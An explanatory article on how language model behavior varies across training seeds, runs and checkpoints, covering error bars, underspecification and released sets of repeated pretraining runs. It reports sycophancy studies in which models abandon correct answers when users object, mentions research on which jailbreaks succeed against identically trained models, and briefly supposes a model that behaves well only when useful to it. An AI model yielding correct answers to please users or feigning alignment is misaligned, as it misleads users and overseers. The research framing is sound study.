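# How Language Model Behavior Varies Across Training Seeds and Checkpoints

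## Models, runs and recipes

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it with an automatic procedure that adjusts its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Because chance enters this procedure at several points, training twice with the same data, code and settings produces two models that behave differently. Each model's behavior also changes during training.

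This variation matters because researchers very often test one model and make claims about many. Suppose a researcher downloads an openly available model, takes a thousand factual questions that it answers correctly, and objects to every answer. In 400 cases the model drops its right answer and agrees with her, a behavior known as sycophancy. She writes that models trained on people's preferences give in to their users. Her experiment supports that claim only for the model she downloaded. She does not know whether the same developer would get the same behavior by training the model again, and she knows even less about other developers' models.

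### How a language model is made

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of training in *Olmo 3* and released the data and intermediate models along with the finished ones. Training starts from random weights, so the model's output is noise at first. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text in shuffled order, one small batch at a time. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would have predicted that batch better. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, processed 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way. Two much shorter stages followed, one on material for code, mathematics and general knowledge and one on long documents. The model at the end of pretraining, before any training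 to follow instructions, is called a *base model*. It can continue a text but is not yet an assistant.

*Post-training* turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers and shifts toward the better one in each. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and the procedure rewards the good ones.

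Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, and each copy is a *checkpoint*. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained a set of small models many times and kept 154 checkpoints from each run: one before the first step, closely spaced checkpoints up to step 512, and one every thousand steps to step 143,000. The model people download is usually the last checkpoint of the last training stage.

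A *recipe* is everything the developer specifies about training: the architecture, the data, the code, the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each change to the weights) and the order of the stages. A *run* is one execution of a recipe from start to finish, and it produces one model. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In pretraining, these are mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. In the code behind PolyPythias, the seed also decides how documents are packed into training sequences, so two seeds produce different sequences as well as a different order. Even with the same seed, a run on other hardware or with other library versions can produce a different model.

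Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, define a recipe in nearly the same way, as whatever determines the outcome of training apart from the random draw. They call a checkpoint "one sample from a recipe". By this definition, the same training procedure on new data is a new recipe. In their fine-tuning experiments, a recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs after they adapted it to a related task.

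Runs are harder to count than the definitions suggest, for two reasons. First, Choi and colleagues study fine-tuning, and their recipes start from a finished base model, so ten runs of one recipe all share a single pretraining run. Anyone who reports "ten runs" has to say where they diverged. Second, developers may select among runs. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times while they tried out learning rates and other settings, which is normal practice. If a developer publishes the best of several attempts, someone who repeats the final recipe once gets an ordinary draw rather than a selected model.

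### The artifact and the procedure

Thousands of research papers have analyzed Google's language model BERT, mostly using one released copy. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) distinguishes the *artifact*, the particular model that an experiment tests, from the *procedure* that made it, which includes the architecture, the training data, the method of setting the starting weights and the objective. An experiment on one checkpoint gives conclusions about the artifact, but researchers usually want conclusions about the procedure. To find out how much the two can differ, Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds.

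"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" tests gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation between the system's gender leanings for 60 occupations and the share of women in those occupations in US labor statistics. Across the 25 runs, accuracy stayed at 62.6 percent, give or take 1.2, while the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to about 0.7. Some of that spread comes from the small classifier trained on top of each model, but pretraining contributed a large part. Two research groups using different runs could correctly report opposite results, one finding almost no occupational gender bias and the other a strong one, but each result would apply only to that group's copy and not to BERT in general.

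Sellam and colleagues also describe how this variation complicates attempts to fix a bias. Suppose a researcher measures a bias score of 0.35 in a checkpoint, applies a remedy and measures 0.25, then trains a new model from scratch with the remedy built in and measures 0.3. Because the score differs so much from seed to seed, the researcher can't tell from three scores and two pretraining runs whether the remedy worked or whether it is better to build it in.

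Choi and colleagues surveyed the model cards (the descriptions that accompany shared models) of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In the random part of their sample, 56 percent of the cards list the exact seed, and in most of those it is 42, the default value in the training software. Three cards out of 198 report results from more than one training run, and none of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models do. A reader can therefore often repeat the training exactly without knowing what results another seed would have given.

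Cost largely explains why so few models are pretrained with more than one seed. The Pythia project, whose models the PolyPythias runs repeat, trained only one copy of each model. *Pythia* (2023) explains that 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took 56 days on 1,024 processors, worth about $2.75 million at market rates, so ten runs would cost more than $27 million. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, so cost is a weaker reason for using only one seed there.

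### Three levels of claim

A claim about a model's behavior can apply to one checkpoint, a recipe, or a family of recipes, meaning all recipes that share some feature, such as a preference optimization stage. The same observation can suggest all three kinds of claim, but each kind needs different evidence.

| The claim is about | In the sycophancy case | What the evidence has to include |
|---|---|---|
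| this checkpoint | "This model drops a right answer in 40 percent of cases." | many test items |
| this recipe | "Models from this recipe drop right answers about that often." | many test items and several independent runs |
| a family of recipes | "Preference optimization makes models drop right answers." | several recipes with the feature, and comparable models without it |

The right level of claim depends on how the model will be used. A company about to deploy the downloaded file needs only the checkpoint claim. A hospital that retrains a published model on its own records needs the recipe claim, because the model used on its patients will be one that nobody has tested yet. Strictly, that claim must be about the new recipe, since training on the hospital's data changes the original one.

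No number of runs of a single recipe can support a claim about a family of recipes. One run from each of a dozen varied recipes can be enough for such a claim, because the spread among those runs already includes the chance variation between runs. However, these runs cannot show that recipe A produces more sycophantic models than recipe B, because there is only one run of each.

The researcher's sentence about preference training is a family claim that many people make. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation of sycophancy, preference-based post-training, on 13 checkpoints from 5 lineages, following each lineage from base model to release as far as the available stages allowed. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, which rules out post-training as the origin of that behavior.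 Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every post-trained checkpoint. Her sentence is about this second behavior, so these results support it better than her single download did, though "post-training" is a safer wording than "preferences". Five lineages are decent evidence for a family claim, but how much two runs within one lineage would differ is a separate question.

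### Measuring a disposition

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing, agreeing or showing a bias, across many situations. Measuring a disposition takes many items (test questions or prompts) and usually several answers to each, because one answer can't show a tendency.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires on traits such as empathy and impulsiveness into 2,262 scenarios. In each scenario, a user asks for advice on choosing between two actions, one of which expresses the trait. They drew 20 answers per scenario from each of 25 models and used another language model to classify which action each answer favored. A scenario's trait-positive rate is the share of answers that favor the trait. Models' self-descriptions predicted their advice poorly.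 For example, models that described themselves as valuing thinking before acting often recommended the impulsive action.

A test result can be reported as an average score over all items or as an *item-level profile*, the model's result on each item. Two runs with the same average can have different profiles. If each refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests, they might refuse the same 30 or have no refusals in common. The average is therefore of little help to someone who relies on the model to refuse a particular request. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured refusal both ways on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They found that the average rate depends strongly on the pretraining data, while the profile depends mostly on the individual pretraining run. So a trait's average can be a property of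 the recipe even when its item-level profile is not.

A score over many items can also be steady and still measure the wrong thing. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory. Someone with a given trait would agree with some of its items ("I worry about things") and disagree with others ("I keep my cool"), but the models tended to favor the same end of the scale on both. This tendency accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. If all of a test's items are worded in one direction, two runs could appear to differ in anxiety when they differ only in their tendency to agree with any statement. Including both kinds of items guards against this and takes little extra work.

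### What the usual error bar leaves out

Careful evaluators report a score with an error bar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the standard method, which treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and estimates how much the score would vary between samples. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. The researcher's score of 40 percent on a thousand questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval from 37 to 43 percent.

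Miller splits the variance behind this interval into two parts, both divided by n. One comes from the choice of questions, some of which are harder than others. The other comes from the randomness of the answers, since a model can respond differently when asked again, and asking each question K times divides that part by K. (Questions that come in related groups need a correction, which in one of his examples tripled the standard error.)

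Both parts assume fixed weights. The interval accounts for variation across similar questions and across answers from the same checkpoint, but not across training runs. With a million questions, it would shrink to a tenth of a point on either side of 40, but it would still describe only that checkpoint. A second run of the recipe could still come out at 31 or 52.

Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, compared a learning approach with itself. They trained the same network many times, changing only the random numbers, and ran a standard significance test over the test items on pairs of the resulting models. If such a test could compare approaches, it should have reported a difference in at most 5 percent of the pairs. Across seven language tasks, it did so in 11 to 34 percent. The test was working correctly, because the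 two models in a pair often did differ. It is a mistake to treat a difference between two models as a difference between two training approaches, since this experiment used only one.

A confidence interval computed only over test items leaves out variation between seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, a system description, reports a gain from a larger training set that vanished when the team retrained with new seeds, even though its interval over test items had excluded zero. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) put the item-sampling error of their Greek reasoning test at ±3.4 points, but scores from three runs that differed only in seed were spread over 7.7 points. An error bar over runs alone also understates uncertainty because it ignores the choice of test items. Sellam and colleagues found that resampling only the seeds or only the test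 items made a difference between two treatments look more certain than resampling both together.

### From one checkpoint to a recipe

A researcher who wants to make a claim about a training recipe would start by listing everything that can differ between two runs, because the list determines which models she needs. She probably can't pretrain them herself, so she would look for a released set of repeated runs with a similar enough recipe. She can then ask every run the same thousand questions and measure how much the average result and the individual answers vary across runs.

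If a behavior varies widely across runs, a researcher will want to know whether the variation comes from pretraining, post-training or the randomness of sampled answers. She should also look at how the results are distributed, since fine-tuning runs sometimes fall into two separate groups, and then no actual model behaves like the average. Saved checkpoints will show her whether the behavior had settled by the end of training or was still changing. It makes sense to test a claim about the behavior statistically only after these checks, counting runs as well as questions as samples, and to work out how many more runs she would need to be sure. Often she will have one run and no way to get another, so she will have to judge her finding by what repeated runs of similar recipes have shown about that kind of trait.

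## What makes two runs of one recipe differ

The first thing that can differ between two runs is the weights the model has before it processes any text. Developers draw these at random, usually from a bell curve centered on zero. The weights can't all start at the same number, because units with identical weights would receive identical adjustments and never learn to do different jobs.

### Where chance enters

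Data order also makes runs differ. Each adjustment depends on the current batch and on the weights that earlier batches left behind, so the same texts in a different order lead to different weights. In PolyPythias the sequences differ too, because the training code shuffles the documents before it packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. One run might fit a news article into a single sequence, while another splits it in two, so the model predicts the second half without having read the first. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore use the term "batch composition" instead of data order. Each of their 45 new runs also changes the starting weights, so comparing two of them can't show whether a difference came from the batches or the starting weights.

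A fine-tuning run inherits most or all of its weights from the base model. The order of the examples and the starting values of any weights the developer adds are still random. BERT, for instance, needs a small extra layer to turn its internal state into a label, and that layer starts out random. A chat assistant usually needs no new layer because its base model already produces text, and the post-training seed in the experiments by Chang and colleagues set only the order of the examples. Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because the model trains on answers sampled from its own predictions.

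Some recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the model can't rely too heavily on any of them. Runs with different seeds switch off different units.

The remaining source of variation is the arithmetic itself, which no seed controls. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many parallel workers and may combine their partial results in a different order each time. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can change the last digits. In one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003 percent. The library they tested had a repeatable mode, but using it reduced speed by about 15 percent. Without that mode, even models trained from the same seed can differ, and the ones that Chang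 and colleagues pretrained did differ in which prompts they refused.

### How a tiny difference becomes a different model

Summers and Dinneen tested whether new starting weights affect a trained model much more than a rounding error does. They used an image classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 copies, varying that source and holding the others fixed. They then measured how much accuracy varied across the copies and how often two copies labeled the same test image differently.

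| What varied between copies | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images on which two copies disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| all sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| one starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The result in the last row explains the others. Summers and Dinneen picked one weight in the first layer and changed it to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In their detailed example, the altered copy's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one pass through the data and by more than 10 points after three. Both copies finished at about 90 percent accuracy, but they were different models.

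Two runs of one recipe separate because every adjustment depends on the current weights. A tiny difference in the weights slightly changes the next adjustment, which changes the one after that, and the difference grows over thousands of steps. Summers and Dinneen found no such effect in a linear classifier, where training has only one best solution, but it appeared when they added a single hidden layer. Any source of randomness that changes the weights at all therefore causes at least this much divergence, and a second source adds very little.

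Earlier studies disagreed about which source matters most. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) lists two that attributed more of the variation to the starting weights than to the data order, and one that found the reverse. Jordan repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment and got the same result they did. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, although Summers and Dinneen saw the same pattern in a small language model of an older design. In the closest test on modern language models, Chang and colleagues pretrained models of a billion weights that shared only their starting weights or only their data order. Neither kind of sharing made the models detectably more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them. So a researcher choosing a set of pretraining runs probably need not worry much about whether its developers varied the starting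 weights or the data order.

### When copies stop drifting apart

Sensitivity to small changes fades before training ends, at least by one measure. To see when it fades, researchers train one model for a while, copy it, and finish training the two copies separately. They can then compare the copies by blending their weights, for example by taking 30 percent of each weight from one copy and 70 percent from the other, and testing the blended model. If every blend along the straight line between the two copies works about as well as the copies themselves, the copies are *linearly connected*. If blends do clearly worse, a barrier separates the copies. Researchers often picture training as walking downhill in a landscape where height stands for error, with linearly connected copies in the same valley.

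Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the two copies different data orders after the split and tested 30 blends of each pair. When they split the copies at the very start, the blends of all but their smallest network did no better than random guessing. When they split the copies later, the barrier shrank and then vanished, which meant that different data orders now led to the same valley. A small image classifier reached that point 3 percent of the way through training, and a larger one trained on about a thousand categories of photographs reached it after 20 percent.

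*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) examines how large a disturbance it takes to put a barrier between two copies of a run. Kwok and colleagues kept the randomness after the split identical for both copies and disturbed one of them once. At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably produced a barrier between the finished copies. The same disturbances had much less effect only 0.5 percent of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large ones, about a tenth the size of the original random weights, left any barrier. Two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order, but renumbering the units of one copy to match the other didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions. Gentler early training and a wider, shallower network both reduced the sensitivity, but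 no combination they tried removed it.

Copies in the same valley can still behave differently on individual items. Summers and Dinneen trained copies identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then let the randomness differ. Accuracy varied almost as much across these copies as across copies that had differed from the start, although by Frankle and colleagues' measure a similar network would have settled into its valley well before the 50th pass. The two results are probably compatible, because settling into a valley doesn't fix the answers a model gives there. Kwok and colleagues also found measurable internal differences between copies with no barrier between them. Since "stable after the first few percent" describes only which valley a model ends up in, it can't be relied on to predict whether a model will refuse a particular request.

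Post-training a language model starts a new round of training from the base model, and sharing a base model doesn't guarantee that ten fine-tuning runs will end in the same place. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the MultiBERTs from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint was the least stable starting point, with the highest barriers between disturbed copies, so sensitivity doesn't always fade with more training. Fine-tuning Olmo, an earlier relative of the Olmo 3 models, on mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pretraining in some cases. Kwok and colleagues suspect that a heavily pretrained model fits its original data so closely that it becomes brittle, though they didn't test this.

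### Many solutions to one problem

Which valley a run ends in matters for a behavior only if models in different valleys behave differently, and that depends on how much the training data determine. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, so a procedure that returns one of them has to choose it on some other basis. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that all do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The procedure selects only for that performance, so something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which of these models it returns. The models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

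D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favor a shortcut that doesn't work elsewhere. One system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks helped on the training data, so the best-scoring model had to use them, and a second run would be expected to have the same fault. An underspecified procedure could produce one model that uses the shortcut and another that doesn't. Repeated runs can therefore distinguish the two failures, since all the runs do badly on a harder test if the data favor the shortcut, but their scores vary if the procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such variation in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and found it in all four.

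### A hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives an early, clear example in language. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small added classifier differed.

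On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, a pair of models gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the questions. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 questions and wrong on another 526. On this test alone, the seed seems to have hardly mattered.

McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models relied on a shortcut. In the training data, when every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first, so a model can score well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. That fails on a pair such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent across the 100 models, with a mean of 19. On another type, where a phrase such as "behind the manager" comes between the subject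 and the verb, accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 percent.

The runs gave similar results on some kinds of trap. With passive sentences ("The senators were helped by the managers", followed by "The senators helped the managers"), none of the 100 models scored above 4 percent. The training data seem to have led every run to the same error on passives without settling how to treat swapped subjects and objects. Testing one model could have shown that it made an error, but it took many runs to show which errors came from the recipe.

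Since all 100 models were fine-tuned from one copy of BERT, the experiment shows only the effect of randomness in fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining too might increase the spread. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that handled shared-word traps relatively well and those that failed lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape.

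### How much of the spread is real

Jordan's analysis is a check on results of this kind, because runs can score differently on a test without differing in quality. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy on the test images had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, so most of the apparent advantage of good seeds was luck with particular images.

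The reason is that, in fully trained networks, errors on different images are nearly independent across runs. In one pair of images, 36.2 percent of runs got the first right and 60.7 percent got the second right. If the two were unrelated, 21.97 percent of runs should get both right, and 21.83 percent did. The test score then varies between runs the way the number of heads varies between sets of coin tosses. Jordan estimates what remains after subtracting this part:

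true variance ≈ variance of the test score − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Here n is the number of test items and εᵢ is the share of runs that get item i wrong. For the fully trained classifier, the standard deviation falls from 0.149 points to 0.033. If the runs were tested on unlimited similar images, they would be almost equally accurate.

Other differences between runs remain after the same correction. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The correction reduced the smaller model's standard deviation from 0.80 points to 0.21, but the larger one's only from 2.24 to 2.08, so the larger model's seeds produced better and worse models. The true variance between image classifiers was also at least six times as large on three sets of photographs that differed systematically from the training images as on photographs that resembled them.

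The spread McCoy and colleagues found is also far too large to come from chance errors on individual test items. If a model's errors on different items were independent, scores on a 100-item test would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and a longer test would lower that limit. The standard deviation on the sentences with swapped subjects and objects was 17 points.

The researcher with her thousand objections would need to make the same correction before calling a spread in sycophancy scores across runs a difference between models. The correction probably wouldn't remove the spread, though. Tests of sycophancy or refusal usually put a model in situations that its training covered thinly, so they are more like the unfamiliar photographs than the ordinary ones.

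### Do early accidents decide what kind of model results?

AI alignment researchers disagree about how much such accidents affect the final model. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger discuss this in terms of path dependence, meaning how sensitive a trained model's behavior is to the details of the training process. If path dependence is low, similar training processes produce essentially the same kind of model, whatever happened early on. When it is high, what a model happens to learn first shapes what it learns later, so two similar processes can produce very different models.

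Path dependence matters for alignment because a training score may not show the disposition that people care about most. A model that has adopted its developers' aims could score the same as one that behaves well only when it seems useful to do so. If path dependence is low, researchers can ask which of the two training tends to produce in general, perhaps because one is a simpler solution. If it is high, the answer could depend on the order in which a particular model picked up its abilities and aims, and a reassuring result from one run would be weak evidence about the next.

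Under low path dependence, runs of one recipe should score alike on a disposition, even on unfamiliar tests, and early differences should shrink as training goes on. Under high path dependence, some dispositions should vary widely between finished runs, and copies of a model that split late in training should resemble each other much more than copies that split early. Both views allow two models of the same kind to differ in detail, so a difference in weights or in answers to a few items doesn't favor either view.

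Jordan's image classifiers are evidence of low path dependence in accuracy, the score that training optimizes. Runs that stopped after four passes through the data had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points, against 0.033 after 64 passes, so early differences in accuracy mostly disappeared with longer training. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models are evidence of high path dependence in a behavior that training left open. Neither result transfers easily to today's assistants. Training directly targets accuracy on familiar images, so agreement there is little evidence about an untested disposition. The BERT models learned their task from one dataset with few counterexamples to the shortcut, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that more varied training data could reduce the spread. Assistants train on far more varied text, but no developer can include an example for every situation.

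It seems more useful to ask about path dependence one disposition at a time than to look for a single answer for all of training. A behavior that post-training rewards directly and often, such as refusing a plainly worded dangerous request, should vary less between runs than one it affects only indirectly, such as how a model responds to a user's third objection. Repeated runs of one recipe test only part of path dependence, which also covers small changes that a developer makes to the recipe on purpose, such as a different learning rate or order of stages.

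## Choosing among the released sets of repeated runs

Few researchers can pretrain a model ten times, so most studies of run-to-run variance start from models that someone else trained. Researchers have produced at least six sets of repeated pretraining runs since 2021, and anyone can download the models from five of them. In 2021, Sellam and colleagues trained the MultiBERTs at Google, and Stanford CRFM (2021), a Stanford University center that studies large models, trained ten GPT-2 models, based on an early text-generating model from OpenAI. Stanford's project is called Mistral but is unrelated to the French company Mistral AI.

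For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues at Meta (2024) trained ten much larger models to find out how far test scores depend on the seed. The PolyPythias runs followed in 2025. The other two sets come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also makes the Olmo models. *DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), compares 25 collections of pretraining text. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models to help test whether variation between one run's checkpoints can stand in for differences between runs.

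| Set | Weights per model | Runs | What differs between runs | Checkpoints per run | Models public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | about 110 million | 25 | starting weights and data order | the final one, plus 28 more for five runs | yes |
| Stanford's GPT-2 runs | 124 and 355 million | 5 per size | the seed | 610 | yes |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | starting weights only | 21 | no |
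| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 per size | starting weights and batch composition | 154 | yes |
| PolyPythias, separated seeds | 160 million | 3 and 3 | data order only, or starting weights only | 154 | yes |
| DataDecide | 14 sizes, 4 million to 1 billion | 3 per data collection and size | starting weights and data order | over 30,000 in the whole set | yes |
| Heineman and colleagues | 1 billion | 10 and 10 | starting weights in one ten, data order in the other | about 160 tested | yes |

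Each team had to divide limited compute among model size, number of runs and length of each run. One MultiBERTs run took four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU processors, or about 1,728 TPU-hours, so the 25 runs took roughly 43,000. A rule of thumb that Magnusson and colleagues use allows a rough comparison of the other sets. It takes compute to be proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By that rule, a PolyPythias run with 410 million weights and 300 billion tokens took about 1.2 times as much compute as a DataDecide run with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens. One of the Meta runs took about 15 times as much as the DataDecide run. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped PolyPythias at 410 million weights because they preferred more seeds and checkpoints to larger models.

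### What the models can do

A set is useful only if its models can show the behavior in question. BERT can't hold a conversation, so the MultiBERTs can't be used to study whether a model gives in when a user objects to its answers. They suit questions about classification, such as whether a system assigns pronouns by gender stereotype, and they include more runs of one recipe than any other set in the table. BERT learned to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one passage follows another, and researchers normally fine-tune it for each task before they test it. A result from the MultiBERTs therefore mixes the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. To average out some of the randomness of fine-tuning, Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 25 models five times per task when they compared the set with the original BERT.

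The MultiBERTs also aren't exact repeats of the original BERT. Google's original training text is no longer available, so Sellam and colleagues used a later collection of books and Wikipedia articles, and they changed a few training settings. On most tasks, the original BERT scores within the range of the 25 new runs, but it beats all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and does worse than they do at answering questions about a passage. If a published finding about the original BERT falls outside the MultiBERTs' range, the cause could be an unusual seed or the changes to the training data and settings.

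The other sets contain models that write text, but they are base models. A researcher can still test a base model by writing the start of a dialogue for it to continue, or by checking which of several answers to a question it assigns the highest probability. Some dispositions barely exist in base models, though. Yao and colleagues found that base models rarely give up a stated answer when someone objects, so a researcher would probably learn little about that kind of sycophancy from these sets.

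Small models may also lack the ability that a test requires. All the PolyPythias models do no better than guessing on four of the eight question sets that van der Wal and colleagues used to measure accuracy, so comparing seeds on those sets can't reveal much. Larger models can have the same problem if their training is short. The Meta models have 7 billion weights, but their training stopped after 210 billion tokens, when they still scored near chance on the standard version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight model for longer, its score on the same exam jumped at around 800 billion tokens. It therefore makes sense to check that the models beat chance on a test before comparing runs on it.

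### Which part of the seed changes

The sets differ in what their developers allowed to vary. The ten Meta runs processed the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They probably don't understate the variance across ordinary runs, since changing either the starting weights or the text order alone seems to make models diverge about as far as changing both.

Two sets of language model runs vary the starting weights and the data order separately. Heineman and colleagues varied the starting weights in ten runs and the data order in ten others, all with a billion weights. PolyPythias has a smaller version of the same design. Besides the ordinary runs, the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists six runs of the 160-million-weight model, three that change only the data order and three that change only the starting weights. Three runs of each kind are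 enough to show that models diverge but too few to show that one source matters more than the other, so the twenty larger runs are better for that comparison.

PolyPythias has an advantage for questions about what a model processed and when, because its developers published a file for each seed that records the order of the training text. A researcher can use these files to reconstruct which documents came before a given checkpoint. If a model suddenly starts to prefer one answer, she can look at what it had just trained on and check whether other runs changed after processing the same text.

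Anyone using all ten PolyPythias runs at the two smallest sizes, 14 and 31 million weights, should first check the original models' training data. The nine new runs at each size use the standard version of the Pile, a large English text collection, but van der Wal and colleagues list the original models as trained on a version with duplicate documents removed. Excluding the original models leaves nine runs at each size and avoids mistaking an effect of the data for an effect of the seed.

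Some runs in these sets went wrong in training. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias runs had sudden jumps in their training error and ended with lower scores than the rest. Some of the Stanford team's runs crashed because numbers grew too large for low-precision arithmetic. The team fixed the crashes by doing that part of the computation in higher precision, but warned that many of the finished runs might still have "structural flaws". It also published the logs of its failed runs.

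Whether to include a faulty run depends on the claim. Researchers describing what a recipe produces should include it, because the next person to use the recipe could get one too. They might leave it out if the claim is about models that a developer would release, since a careful developer could notice the fault and start again. In either case, they should not exclude runs based on the trait under study. Dropping a run because its bias score looks odd, for example, would remove variation they are trying to measure.

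### Many checkpoints or many data collections

To find out when a behavior appears, a researcher needs closely spaced checkpoints from several runs. Stanford CRFM's runs have the most, with one saved every 100 steps between steps 2,000 and 20,000 and every 1,000 steps after that, up to step 400,000. *Download Models*, a page from Stanford CRFM, lists the size of one checkpoint as 1.8 gigabytes for the smaller model and 4.9 for the larger, so all 610 checkpoints from a single run of the smaller model take up about 1.1 terabytes. The full set is 22 terabytes, and in 2021 the team offered to mail the data on hard drives because hosting it all was too expensive. The team later put the models on Hugging Face.

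PolyPythias has fewer checkpoints per run, most of them a thousand steps apart, but twice as many runs per size. MultiBERTs has intermediate checkpoints for only five of its 25 runs, and they are much farther apart, at intervals of 20,000 steps early in training and 100,000 steps later. Google also hosts these on Hugging Face, including one saved before any training. All 165 MultiBERTs checkpoints take up only 68 gigabytes, so they are the easiest set to store.

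DataDecide was built to test how often experiments with small models correctly predict which of two collections of pretraining text will produce the better large model. Developers rely on such experiments when training a large model on each collection is too expensive. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections, with three seeds for each combination, or 1,050 models in total. They call each collection a *data recipe*. The term is narrower than "recipe", since the same data recipe at two model sizes counts as two recipes.

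The design also lets a researcher compare the effect of the data on any trait with the effect of the run, by measuring how much the three runs on one data recipe differ from each other and how much the averages of the 25 recipes differ. Only the models with a billion weights have three complete runs per recipe, so those 75 models are the natural place to start. At the other sizes, Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third runs at 25 percent of the target compute, so a comparison there could mistake the effect of shorter training for that of a different seed.

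The answer depends on which collections are in the set. Many of the 25 are variations on one another. One group takes the large Dolma collection and removes computer code, both code and mathematics, or Reddit posts. Another mixes Dolma with a filtered web collection in three proportions. If the choice of collection has little effect on some trait, that may only be because these collections are similar. A collection in another language, or one made up mostly of fiction, might make a much larger difference.

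### From base models to assistants

For larger models and complete post-training, the best choice is Ai2's series of OLMo, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. OLMo 2 comes in four sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The smallest went through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and two stages of reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues published the models and data from each stage of Olmo 3. Researchers can follow a trait through the whole training of one of these models, which the seed sets don't allow.

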